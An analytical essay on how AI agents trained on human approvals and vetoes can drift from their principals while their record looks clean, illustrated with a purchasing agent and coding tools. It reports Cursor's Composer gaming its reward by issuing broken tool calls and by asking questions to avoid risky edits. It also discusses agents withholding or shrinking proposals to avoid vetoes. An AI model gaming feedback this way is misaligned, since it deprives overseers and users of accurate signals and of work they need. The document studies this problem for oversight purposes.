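# How AI systems that learn from vetoes lose information about what their principals would reject

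## Proposals, vetoes and the argument that learning hides the boundary

Many AI systems need a person's approval before they act. The system drafts a payment, an email or a code change, and the person accepts or rejects it. Developers can then train the system on these decisions so that its later drafts suit the person better. But a system that has learned to avoid rejection submits very little that the person would reject, so its record provides less and less information about where the person's limit lies or whether that limit has moved.

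The arrangement is older than computers. The United States Army's doctrine of completed staff work asks a subordinate to study a problem, weigh the options and bring a single recommendation, so the superior only has to approve or disapprove it. The software equivalent is the approval gate, which *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes as a sequence in which fixed rules block dangerous actions, other rules let low-risk actions through, and a human decides the rest. So the human sees only part of what the system does, even before any learning takes place.

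### The purchasing agent

Suppose a firm lets an AI agent handle its purchasing. The agent reads stock levels and staff requests, drafts orders, and sends each draft to a manager. She accepts most of them and vetoes any above a certain sum, which she has never stated and may never have worked out even for herself. The agent is the proposer, the system that puts forward actions for approval. The manager is both the principal, whose preferences the agent should serve, and the reviewer, who accepts or vetoes each proposal. The principal and the reviewer can also be different people. If the manager goes on leave and an assistant takes over the approvals, the assistant becomes the reviewer and the manager remains the principal.

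A veto is a reviewer's rejection of an order before it goes out. The veto rate is the share of submitted orders that the reviewer vetoes, so it excludes orders that the agent considered but dropped.

The acceptance boundary is the line between the orders the manager would accept and those she would reject. Suppose it lies at $10,000 and the agent has learned to keep its orders at or below $8,000. The agent's margin is the distance between its largest orders and the boundary, in this case $2,000. This example is simplified because the boundary depends only on an order's cost. A real manager also cares about suppliers and delivery dates, and may change her mind about either while her spending limit stays the same.

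Real verdicts are also noisy. The same manager may accept a $10,500 order on one day and refuse it on another, so the boundary needs a statistical definition: it is the point at which a veto has probability one half. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, work with the same line under the name "acceptance frontier". In their model of a user who accepts or rejects an assistant's proposals,

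P(accept) = σ(κ[ΔV − ρ·g(d)]).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and turns zero into one half. ΔV is what the user gains by accepting, d is how far the proposal departs from the present state, and g(d) is the burden of checking a change of that size. ρ is how much weight this user gives that burden, and κ is how decisively she responds. The boundary is where the gain equals the weighted burden, at ΔV = ρ·g(d). In this model, a user may veto a proposal because it offers too little or because it is too much work to check. If the manager vetoes a $9,000 order with sixty lines on a Friday afternoon, she may be objecting to the work of checking it rather than to the sum.

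In a cruder version of the formula, where only the dollar amount counts, the chance that an order of x dollars is vetoed is σ((x − 10,000)/1,000). An order of $8,000 is then vetoed about 12 times in 100, and an order of $5,000 less than once in 100. The agent can push its veto rate almost as low as it likes by widening its margin, whether or not it knows where the boundary is. But the firm then goes without some orders it needed, because the agent never drafted them.

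A preference shift is a change in what the principal wants. It tightens the boundary if the principal accepts less than before and loosens it if they accept more. After a budget cut, the manager might approve at most $7,000; after a good year, she might approve $15,000. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that keep notes on what each user likes, and describes such an assistant after a shift as "confidently wrong". Its notes record that the user likes Coke, but the user has switched to Sprite, and nothing in the notes marks the entry as out of date.

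### How a system learns from verdicts

The most direct method is to turn verdicts into a reward. Developers score an accepted order as 1 and a vetoed one as 0, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make orders like the accepted ones more probable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends storing users' thumbs up and thumbs down for this purpose, including for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models on people's ratings. The book also counts a user's edits as a training signal. If the manager cuts a $12,000 order to $9,500 and then accepts it, the change gives the agent much more information than a bare veto would.

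Developers can also leave the proposing model unchanged and add a second model to filter its drafts. The filter, trained on past verdicts, estimates the chance that the reviewer would reject a draft and holds back those that look too risky. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes one such filter, a critic trained on human feedback that gates the actions of a customer-support assistant. The critic learns more than which actions are wrong. By the paper's estimate, 37.2% of the operators' rejections over four days reflected their own preferences or optional steps. With a filter in place, the purchasing agent could keep drafting $12,000 orders indefinitely without the manager ever seeing one.

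A system with written memory can learn from vetoes without a change to any model's parameters. It keeps a file of notes and reads it before each task. After a veto, it might add a line such as "equipment orders above $10,000 refused". The coding agents in *TellOnce* (2026) store users' corrections in this way. When the simulated user in those experiments has no objection, it issues no correction, and the agent has nothing new to store. The system can also learn without the reviewer's reasons. *FINCOSMOS* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in finance, withholds the evaluator's reasons, but an agent with a memory file still reduced its failed checks on the median task from 6.3 per session to 2.6.

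Whichever method the firm uses, the agent receives a verdict only on the orders it submits, so its choices determine what data it learns from. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) call this an ML (machine learning) model feedback loop. In their examples, a hiring algorithm learns about the skills only of candidates the employer hired, a lender learns who repays only among people who got a loan, and a predictive policing system records crime only where the police patrol. They add that there is no such loop when the new data arrive regardless of the decision.

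If the purchasing agent's estimate of the limit is too high, it will eventually submit an order above the true limit, and the veto will correct the estimate. But if the estimate is too low, at $6,000, the agent submits no larger orders and so never gets the acceptances that would show the mistake.

People can reduce the data further by changing how they use the system. Pagan and colleagues describe speech recognition that works badly for non-native speakers, who stop using the product, so the model then receives training data only from native speakers. Similarly, staff at the firm who notice that the agent never buys anything expensive may stop asking it to, and then even the raw requests no longer include a case that would test the limit.

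### What a small number of vetoes can mean

Few vetoes can mean strong control, as writers on government recognized long before anyone trained a model. In the 1930s the political scientist Carl Friedrich proposed the rule of anticipated reactions, which he later named in a chapter title of *Man and His Government* (1963). Under this rule, people adjust their conduct to what someone with power over them would refuse, so that person's influence leaves hardly any trace. Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official of the British Foreign Office, had said that public opinion forced the office to change its policy only once, over Venezuela. Friedrich answered that officials considered almost daily how the public and Parliament would react to a given move, and avoided further reversals by guessing correctly. By his rule, even one visible reversal suggests that influence is present throughout the relationship.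 Hamilton (1788) had expected much the same of the American president's veto, writing in *The Federalist 73* that it would often restrain legislators through the "bare apprehension of opposition".

Rare vetoes can mean that a principal has effective control or none at all, and counting them does not show which. Weingast and Moran (1982), in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, faced the same problem with the United States Congress and its regulatory agencies. They pointed out that hearings and investigations would be just as rare if the threat of them worked, although other scholars had taken their rarity as evidence that the agencies ran themselves. Weingast and Moran therefore compared the caseload of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive selling and unfair competition, with the political leanings of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw it. Between 1964 and 1976, the mix of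 cases closely followed the senators' views.

Then the principal changed. After the 1976 election, only two of the subcommittee's six members had served on it the year before, and its average score on a liberal pressure group's rating of legislators fell from 57 in 1977 to 26 in 1979. The commission had many proceedings under way and could not change course immediately. Hostile hearings followed in 1979, and then sanctions. The subcommittee's preferences had shifted in a way that tightened the boundary, and the shift was conspicuous because the commission was already doing work that the new boundary ruled out. If the commission had stayed well inside the old boundary, there would have been much less to hold hearings about.

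Congress could also report the opposite error, and as late as 1977 it was criticizing the commission for moving too slowly. A veto cannot express that complaint, because it applies only to something already proposed. Friedrich's officials could also consult newspapers and Parliament, and the commission's chairman from 1977 had been chief of staff of the Senate committee that oversaw it. These officials could anticipate objections from much more than past refusals, which may be all the purchasing agent has.

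### The argument in five premises

Together, these points form an argument that a good record of approvals can hide a growing gap between what the proposer does and what its principal wants.

1. Training on vetoes lowers the veto rate. As the agent learns, the manager finds less and less to reject.
2. A verdict that the proposer could have predicted teaches it little. If the agent is already nearly certain that a $5,000 order will pass, her acceptance leaves its estimate of the limit about where it was.
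3. Some false beliefs about the boundary, and some preference shifts, then cause no veto. A manager who would now sign for $15,000 accepts each $8,000 order exactly as she did before.
4. The vetoes that remain come from a reviewer whom their rarity has changed. After months of sound orders she may not read the next one as she read the first.
5. No other channel reports the shift. Nobody tells the agent about it, and the agent does not ask.

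The conclusion is that the proposer can drift from its principal while its record looks perfect. This can happen without bad intent or any change in the proposer, which may draft the same orders year after year while the manager's wishes change.

Each premise can fail. An agent that learns the boundary precisely might work closer to it and draw as many vetoes as before, which would contradict the first premise. Verdicts that each teach almost nothing might add up over a thousand orders, which would weaken the second. The third claims only that "some" errors and shifts are silent, so its importance depends on how many there are and how much harm they do. If the manager lowers her limit to $7,000 while the agent is still submitting $8,000 orders, she should veto them, and the shift would not be silent. On the fourth, *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that reviewers of AI-written code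 approved more of it as they gained experience, but reviewers might also give more thought to a veto when vetoes are rare.

The fifth premise is largely a matter of design. The system in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) seeks further feedback from its user only when its failure rate rises above a baseline, so it asks nothing when its record is clean. Liang and colleagues instead add a second channel that lets the user complain after the assistant has acted. This works for the wrong drink, which the user can see, but less well for a purchase that the manager would have welcomed but nobody proposed.

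The argument depends on some premises more than others. If the fourth is false and the manager stays as attentive as on her first day, she still cannot rule on an order that never reaches her, so a weaker form of the conclusion holds. Without the third, the argument fails, because every error and every shift would eventually show up as a veto. The fifth can easily be false, since the manager might write down her new limit and the agent might read it. The agent would then know about that change, however few vetoes she had cast.

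## How training on vetoes lowers the veto rate

AI coding tools offer the best public test of the first premise, because programmers accept or reject huge numbers of their suggestions and some companies train on those decisions. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which predicts the programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor turns programmers' decisions into a reward for reinforcement learning (RL).

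These verdicts are more casual than the manager's. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), which reproduces Cursor's method, counts a suggestion as rejected if the user makes another edit or lets ten seconds pass. This records a veto even when the programmer was simply typing fast.

### A reward that makes silence worthwhile

In Cursor's worked example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

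0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximizes the reward shows no suggestion when p is lower. Cursor's production reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and possible jumps to other places in the code.

The developer can set the threshold at t by scoring an accepted order as 1 − t and a vetoed one as −t, which makes the expected reward p − t, where p is the probability of acceptance. A simpler reward of 1 for an accepted order and 0 for a vetoed one creates no threshold. If submitting nothing also earns 0, any order with some chance of being accepted is worth submitting.

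With Cursor's numbers, the purchasing agent would submit requested orders of up to about $11,100, where the manager still accepts one in four. That is above her $10,000 boundary, so the agent would keep getting vetoes. If the firm penalized vetoes harshly enough to spare her almost all of them, setting t at 95%, the agent would stop at about $7,060, leaving a wide margin below her boundary.

Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher accept rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so nearly all of the reduction was in rejected suggestions.

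Cursor did not publish the old model's accept rate. ITPro's *GitHub: 30% of Copilot coding suggestions are accepted* gives an older average of 30% across 934,533 users of GitHub Copilot, a competing tool. If Tab also started at 30%, users accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions the old model made and rejected 70. The new model makes 79 suggestions in their place, of which users accept about 30 and reject about 49. If Tab started at 50%, rejections would fall from 50 to 28.

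GitHub's *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* (2025) gives similar figures for a Copilot feature that also predicts the next edit. The table applies the same arithmetic to them. It compares each release with the one before and assumes that users had accepted 30 suggestions in 100 and rejected 70.

| Release (2025) | Change in suggestions shown | Change in acceptance rate | Accepted (was 30) | Rejected (was 70) |
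|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot next edit, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | 39 | 79 |
| Copilot next edit, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 30 | 51 |
| Cursor Tab, September | −21% | +28% | 30 | 49 |
| Copilot next edit, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | 29 | 47 |

The April release lowered the veto rate, but the number of vetoes rose because the model made more suggestions. The other three releases lowered both, and users accepted about as many suggestions as before or slightly fewer.

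Only Cursor's figures come from training on users' verdicts. GitHub's reinforcement learning used rewards from another language model that graded the suggestions, and the company deliberately made its May model less eager after developers complained of too many suggestions. A company can therefore produce the same pattern on purpose. Cursor did not publish results for a model trained without the penalty, so its figures do not show how much of the change the penalty caused.

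### Better proposals, safer proposals and no proposal

An agent can reduce its vetoes by making a better proposal, a safer one, or none. Suppose a manager refuses a $12,000 machine because she wanted a second quotation. The agent might learn this and make a better proposal next time by attaching one. It might make a safer proposal, for a weaker $7,000 machine that she will certainly approve. Or it might drop the request. All three lower the veto rate, but only the better proposal gets the firm the machine it asked for.

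GitHub met the problem of safe proposals in Copilot's ordinary code completion, which it had first optimized for the highest possible acceptance rate. *The road to better completions* (GitHub, 2025) explains that focusing heavily on that rate could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub therefore added other targets, including how many accepted characters the programmer keeps. An early version trained by reinforcement learning then made its completions too long by padding them with comments, until GitHub penalized the comments.

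The simplest way for a system to withhold proposals is to filter them. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, trained a filter on user logs and added it to its code completion. According to JetBrains' *AI Code Completion* (2025), the acceptance rate rose by about 50% and explicit cancellations fell by about 40%, while the share of code that users wrote through completion held steady. Such filters can predict users' decisions well. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) describes a model that predicted, before a suggestion appeared, whether the developer would accept it. The model was 92.2% accurate on data balanced between acceptances and rejections.

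An earlier paper, *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023), used 535 programmers' verdicts on 168,000 suggestions and found that a filter could have hidden a quarter of them, 95% of which the programmers would have rejected. For every 100 suggestions, the filter hides 25, including about one that the programmer would have accepted. The researchers could calculate this only because the programmers had seen all 100. Once such a filter is running, nobody sees the 25, so the developer gets no verdicts on them and can't use verdicts to tell whether the share of good ones among them has grown.

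Cursor meant Tab to stay silent at times, but nobody intended the avoidance that training produced in its coding agent, Composer. Composer carries out whole tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. Cursor trains it on users' responses, producing a new version as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), describes two ways the model had escaped negative reward.

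Cursor at first discarded any training example that contained a broken tool call, meaning an invalid request to read a file or run a command. A discarded example carried no penalty, whereas a failed task earned a negative reward, so training favoured broken calls on tasks where failure was likely. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. They do not explain how they noticed the problem.

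The other involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and code it didn't write could not lower its score, so it began asking questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, and a question can be a good way to learn what the user would reject. Left unchanged, though, the reward would have kept favoring questions, and the edit rate would have fallen steeply. The engineers noticed the change because they were monitoring the edit rate, and they modified the reward to stabilize it. The edit rate showed the change because it measures how much the model proposes, which a veto rate does not.

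Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch in a live product than in a simulation, because real users want their work done and will not put up with them. That is plausible when the user has asked for something and gets a question or an error message instead. The argument is weaker for the purchasing agent, because the manager may never have asked for the orders that the agent stops drafting.

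### Why the training signal fades

As vetoes become rare, training has less to work with. Cursor uses a policy gradient, a method in which the model samples an action and training then makes that action more or less probable according to its reward. The average update is

E[∇ log π(a) · R(a)].

Here π(a) is the model's probability of choosing action a, R(a) is the reward, and ∇ log π(a) is the direction to move the parameters to make a more probable. If every action earns the same reward, the average update is that reward times the average of ∇ log π(a). The average of ∇ log π(a) is always zero because probabilities add up to one, so any increase in some requires an equal decrease in others.

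Suppose the purchasing agent drafts a $5,000 order with probability 0.6 and a $12,000 order with probability 0.4, and a single parameter controls the split. In the standard setup, ∇ log π is 0.4 for the smaller order and −0.6 for the larger. If the manager accepts both and each acceptance earns 1, the average update is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. If she vetoes the larger order and a veto earns 0, the average update is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the agent shifts towards the smaller order. Once this shift has reduced the larger order to 1% of drafts, the average update is only 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, which makes the training signal about 24 times weaker than it was at the start.

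The cancellation holds only on average, so any single acceptance still changes the parameters, but the change is noise. Under Tab's reward, even if users accepted everything, a suggestion would earn 0.75 and silence 0, so training would still push the model to suggest more. But it wouldn't teach the model which of two acceptable suggestions to make.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general result of this kind. For a given input, the size of the expected update is at most

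6 · L · γ · (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3),

where L is the length of the output and γ measures how sensitive the model is to its parameters. When all likely outputs earn about the same reward, the update almost disappears, even if that reward is far below the best available. An agent that drafts only small orders, all accepted, could be stuck in this way while the firm goes short of equipment. In experiments, Razin and colleagues found many such inputs in three of seven text datasets. A higher learning rate did not solve the problem, nor did extra randomness, but a short period of training on example answers helped. For the purchasing agent, that would mean someone showing it some larger orders that the manager would want.

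Many reasoning models learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has the same weakness in an exact form. GRPO samples several answers to one question and gives each an advantage, a number that sets the direction and strength of its update:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the group contributes nothing. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found such collapse in 28–45% of training batches on mathematics problems, although the loss and accuracy curves looked normal. In some of the collapsed groups every answer was wrong, so success doesn't explain the whole figure. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, tracked success separately and found that the share of questions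 the model answered correctly every time kept rising during training.

*DAPO* addresses this by sampling extra questions and discarding those that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. With this step, the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 42 to 50. He et al. add invented reward values to the uniform groups to make the advantages non-zero, and report accuracy gains of 4 to 6 percentage points. Neither fix transfers easily to the purchasing agent. The firm cannot discard its routine orders and ask for difficult ones, and invented rewards allow the model to update but add no verdicts from the manager. GRPO also needs several answers to the same request, whereas a deployed assistant normally gets one verdict on one proposal. RLinf therefore used a different algorithm in its reproduction, with a language model standing in for the users.

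Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that when all attempts are equally correct but differ slightly in other scored behaviour, dividing by the tiny standard deviation greatly magnifies those differences. Cursor therefore omits the division. With the division, a proposer that has run out of informative verdicts may start learning from trivial ones.

### Narrower proposals

Training can also make a model's outputs more alike, so that it tests the boundary in fewer places. Most of the evidence comes from tasks where a program checks the answer, and it applies to human vetoes only by analogy. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) studied training on such tasks and found that the breadth of correct solutions in samples of eight fell by 42–72% in the larger models and by 98–99% in the smallest. It could fall even while the success rate rose. *Locked at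 the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) found that most of the loss occurs in the first step of a solution. Among valid solutions, the model's coverage of the possible kinds of opening dropped from 0.932 to 0.571. For the purchasing agent, the corresponding step is choosing what kind of order to draft, which it does before the manager sees anything.

The narrowing can spread beyond the cases that produced it. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that once a model had settled on answers to the questions it could solve, its answers to unsolved questions also became less varied. By analogy, an agent that has found one reliable way to order stationery might also try fewer ways of ordering laboratory equipment, even though it has received hardly any verdicts on those orders.

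However, reinforcement learning may not be the main cause of lost variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much answers varied in meaning after each training stage of Olmo 3, a family of models with public data and checkpoints. One version lost 62% of its original variety when it learned to imitate example answers, then regained 4 points during reinforcement learning. A second version lost 38% through imitation, 23% through training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 5% through reinforcement learning. Models that went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93%.

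Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues checked this by measuring variety among correct outputs alone. On a test of following precise instructions, 83.4% of the decline remained, but on a set of programming problems only 38% did. A reviewer would welcome seeing fewer bad proposals, but she is worse off when she loses acceptable ones that she might have preferred.

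Cursor reports a more favourable result for Composer 2, whose average score and best score over several attempts both improved during reinforcement learning. A model that was only concentrating on familiar solutions would have improved mainly on the average. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) helps explain why the findings differ. Training enabled the model to solve some problems that the original model had failed in 256 attempts, but with longer training it lost the ability to solve others, and the total number it could solve could fall. Whether that total rises or falls may therefore depend on the amount of training.

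### Plentiful dissatisfaction in chat logs

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that complaints about widely used assistants are common. It uses 88,920 real conversations with ChatGPT, which earlier researchers had labelled with the help of GPT-4. Users showed dissatisfaction in 11.96% of the conversations and satisfaction in only 5.04%. This suggests that training on rejection has not removed most of what people reject.

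These numbers are good evidence against the idea that vetoes will vanish in general use, but weaker evidence against the first premise, which concerns a system trained on its own users' verdicts. The labels were added later, from an archive, and nobody had trained the model on these complaints and returned it to the same people. Complaining about an answer also differs from vetoing an action, and satisfied users often leave without comment, so the numbers probably undercount satisfaction.

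Composer comes closer to a direct test, because Cursor trained it on users' responses and compared the result with the existing version. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. If that is a relative change, about 97 of every 100 complaints remained. The drop is consistent with the premise that training on vetoes lowers the veto rate, but it is small. Frequent updates might add up to a much larger drop, but Jackson and colleagues do not report the complaint rate over a long period.

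*DRIFT* also shows a way to keep learning when new rejections are scarce. When a model generates both the preferred and the rejected answer for its own training, the two improve together and become too similar to teach it much. Wang and colleagues instead use an answer that a real user disliked as the rejected one, and pair it with a new answer from the current model. With a 7-billion-parameter model, performance rose over four rounds and then slipped slightly, while two competing methods peaked after the first round. The purchasing agent could likewise keep learning from the manager's old vetoes, although it could not learn from them that she has since changed her mind.

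### When the loop does not close

The veto rate keeps falling only if verdicts reach the training process and later proposals resemble the earlier ones. An agent that reorders the same supplies every month meets the second condition. If the firm opens a laboratory, the agent must order chemicals it has no verdicts on, and vetoes return. Improvement can also stall on familiar work. GitHub tested nearly thirty candidate models over the summer of 2025 and found none good enough to replace the one it had released in May.

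Vetoes also continue because users differ. Some developers told GitHub that its edit suggestions were too eager, while others wanted them sooner and more often. Similarly, a purchasing agent might serve two managers, with limits of $10,000 and $6,000, without being able to tell them apart. If both are as inconsistent as the manager in the earlier example, an $8,000 order has an 88% chance of approval from the first and a 12% chance from the second. The average is 50%, well above Cursor's threshold, so the agent keeps submitting such orders and about half are vetoed. To avoid those vetoes, it would have to learn each manager's limit separately. GitHub is exploring a similar adjustment to each developer's style.

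Acceptance can also rise without any training on verdicts. ITPro reports that Copilot users accepted 28.9% of suggestions in their first three months and 32.1% in the next three. They may have learned when the tool was useful, or the people who disliked it may have stopped using it.

Many verdicts are never used in training. GitHub has trained its models since 24 April 2026 on data from Free, Pro and Pro+ users who have not opted out, under its *Updates to GitHub Copilot interaction data usage policy* (2026). The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models starting April 2026* lists users' feedback among the data, and adds that internal tests with data from Microsoft employees had already raised acceptance rates. The policy does not affect Business and Enterprise customers, though GitHub expects the training to improve its models for everyone. A company on a Business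 plan may therefore see fewer rejections because the model was trained on other people's verdicts, even though the company's own verdicts are not used.

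## What one verdict reveals, and why disagreement is valuable

The second premise is that the agent can't learn much from each verdict, because it already knows what most of them will be. If it could learn a lot from each one, rarer vetoes would matter less. Information theory and statistics give ways to measure how little it learns.

### The information in a yes or no

The entropy of a verdict measures how uncertain the verdict is before it arrives. If the manager will veto an order with probability p, the entropy in bits is

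H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

At a veto probability of 50%, a verdict, like a coin toss, has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no answer. At 39%, the entropy is still 0.96 bits. It falls to 0.19 bits at 3% and 0.011 bits at 0.1%, where about 88 verdicts have the combined entropy of one coin toss.

The entropy at the average veto rate is only an upper limit on what the agent learns from a verdict. Suppose half its orders cost $1,000, half cost $50,000, and the agent already knows that the manager vetoes only the $50,000 orders. The average veto rate is 50%, which gives an entropy of 1 bit, but the agent learns nothing because it could have predicted every verdict.

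A verdict can also be uncertain because the manager is inconsistent. Even an agent that knew the boundary was exactly $10,000 could not predict her verdict on a $10,000 order. That verdict has an entropy of 1 bit, and the agent learns nothing about the boundary from it. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, therefore subtract the noise:

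information = H(average veto probability) − average of H(veto probability if the boundary were known).

Suppose the agent thinks the limit is equally likely to be $8,000 or $12,000. With the noise from the earlier example, the manager would veto a $10,000 order 88% of the time under the lower limit and 12% under the higher one. The average is 50%, so her verdict has 1 bit of entropy, of which 0.53 bits are noise and 0.47 are information about the limit. Her verdict on a $5,000 order would provide only 0.02 bits of information, because she would almost certainly accept it under either limit.

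*Galaxy Zoo* (2019), which uses this method to choose galaxies for people to classify, explains that the best cases are those for which possible models make confident but conflicting predictions. Houlsby and colleagues point out that without the subtraction, a learner may keep asking about cases that are uncertain only because the answers are noisy. The purchasing agent would then keep sending the manager orders on which she has no settled view.

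### How many orders it takes to find the boundary

A second calculation shows how precisely the agent can locate the boundary. The earlier formula for the chance of a veto can be written generally as σ((x − b)/s), where b is the boundary ($10,000 in the example) and s is the width of the zone in which the manager's verdicts are inconsistent ($1,000).

Each verdict pushes the agent's estimate of b up or down. A veto pushes it down with a strength of (1 − p)/s, and an acceptance pushes it up with a strength of p/s. If the agent expects a veto with probability 1%, an acceptance therefore has a strength of only 0.01/s, while a veto has 0.99/s. The average squared strength is

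p(1 − p)² / s² + (1 − p)p² / s² = p(1 − p)/s².

Statisticians call this quantity the Fisher information of one verdict. After n verdicts on orders of the same size, the standard error of the estimated boundary is about s/√(n·p(1 − p)). To reduce it to 0.1s, or $100 in this example, the agent needs 100/(p(1 − p)) verdicts.

| Chance of a veto | Size of order | Entropy of one verdict (bits) | Verdicts needed for a standard error of $100 |
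|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10,000 | 1 | 400 |
| 39% | $9,550 | 0.96 | 420 |
| 3% | $6,520 | 0.19 | 3,400 |
| 1% | $5,400 | 0.08 | 10,100 |
| 0.1% | $3,090 | 0.011 | 100,100 |

An agent that submits 50 orders a week would need eight weeks at the boundary, 16 months at a 3% veto rate and almost four years at 1%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of training on people's preferences, gives the same formula for choices between two answers and concludes that choices with nearly certain outcomes contribute little information. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) compare such a choice to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

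Information from predictable verdicts does accumulate, but slowly. For a product like Cursor's Tab, which handles hundreds of millions of requests a day, 10,100 verdicts are very few, so the premise matters little if all users share one boundary. It matters much more for a boundary that belongs to one person, such as the manager's spending limit.

The larger numbers in the table are also optimistic, because they are calculated for an agent that knows the shape of the curve. If the agent submits only $6,520 orders and she vetoes 3% of them, the boundary could equally be $8,260 with s at $500, $10,000 with s at $1,000, or $13,480 with s at $2,000. The vetoes might even be misclicks that have nothing to do with price. More orders of the same size would not help the agent choose between these explanations.

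To learn both b and s, the agent needs orders of different sizes. A common criterion, D-optimality, chooses the sizes that maximize the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, which minimizes the joint uncertainty about b and s. For this curve, the best design places half the orders at about $8,460, which the manager vetoes roughly 18% of the time, and half at about $11,540, which the manager vetoes roughly 82% of the time. The agent therefore learns more about b and s together from orders on both sides of the boundary than from orders exactly on it.

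Shen and colleagues found a similar advantage when they compared eight rules for choosing which pairs of answers to label, using three language models and two sets of conversations. D-optimal rules performed better and more consistently than the rest, including a rule that chose the most uncertain pairs. They also worked better when the researchers retrained after small batches of labels. But existing reward models, not people, supplied all the labels, so the experiments did not test how well the rules work when reviewers are tired or inconsistent.

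Knowing the boundary precisely isn't always useful. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) argues that the method of Houlsby and colleagues rewards any reduction in uncertainty about a model, even one that does not improve the predictions that matter. If the agent locates a $10,000 limit to within $100, the firm gains a lot when staff often need $9,500 machines, but nothing when they never want anything above $6,000.

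### What a record without vetoes rules out

Suppose the manager has vetoed nothing. Medical statisticians use the rule of three for such cases. If an event has not happened in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. This comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p, the probability at which the event would still have a 5% chance of never happening in n cases. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications.

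After 100 orders without a veto, the chance of a veto on the next similar order could therefore be as high as 3%. After 1,000, it could be as high as 0.3%. The rule only covers similar orders, so if all the earlier ones cost $5,000, it puts no limit on the chance of a veto for a $12,000 order.

Together, the rule and the logistic curve give a lower limit for the boundary. If s is $1,000 and the manager has accepted 100 orders of $5,000, the boundary is probably above about $8,500, since a lower one would probably have produced at least one veto. But the record sets no upper limit. Boundaries of $12,000, $15,000 and $50,000 would all very likely produce the same record of no vetoes. If the manager were perfectly consistent, the acceptances would show only that her boundary is above $5,000.

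The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed the event if it had happened. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, advises researchers who find no events to check how thoroughly anyone looked for them. Similarly, if a manager approves a hundred orders without opening them, her approvals are not evidence that she would have accepted the orders had she read them.

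*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes a different criticism of the rule, that a deliberately cautious limit can lead to worse decisions later. It argues that analysts should instead use everything they know beforehand. If similar managers veto one $5,000 order in 1,000, an agent that has seen 100 orders and no vetoes need not act as though the risk were 3%. The other managers' veto rate helps only if this manager resembles them, and 100 orders without a veto do little to confirm that.

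### Surprising approvals and predictable vetoes

An approval can be as informative as a veto, because what matters is how uncertain the verdict was beforehand, and p(1 − p) is the same at 97% as at 3%. The manager would veto a $13,480 order about 97% of the time. If she approves it, the approval pushes the agent's estimate up as strongly as a veto of a $6,520 order pushes it down.

A veto that the agent expected gives it as little information as an approval that it expected. If the agent proposes a $500,000 yacht, the manager will reject it, and the agent will learn nothing new about her limit. If a firm set a minimum veto rate to keep its agent informed, the agent could therefore meet that rate by proposing a few absurd orders each week, without improving its estimate of her limit.

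An agent with a wide margin submits only orders that it expects to pass, so only a veto can be surprising. Vetoes therefore look like the valuable part of its record, but approvals of doubtful orders would be just as useful if the agent submitted such orders.

A surprising verdict still needs checking. If the manager vetoes a $3,000 order, her limit may have dropped or she may have clicked the wrong button. In the logistic model, a single push can't exceed 1/s, but that maximum is still a thousand times the push from an approval the agent expected with probability 99.9%. A second, similar order would help the agent tell a new limit from a mistaken click.

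### Who disagrees with whom

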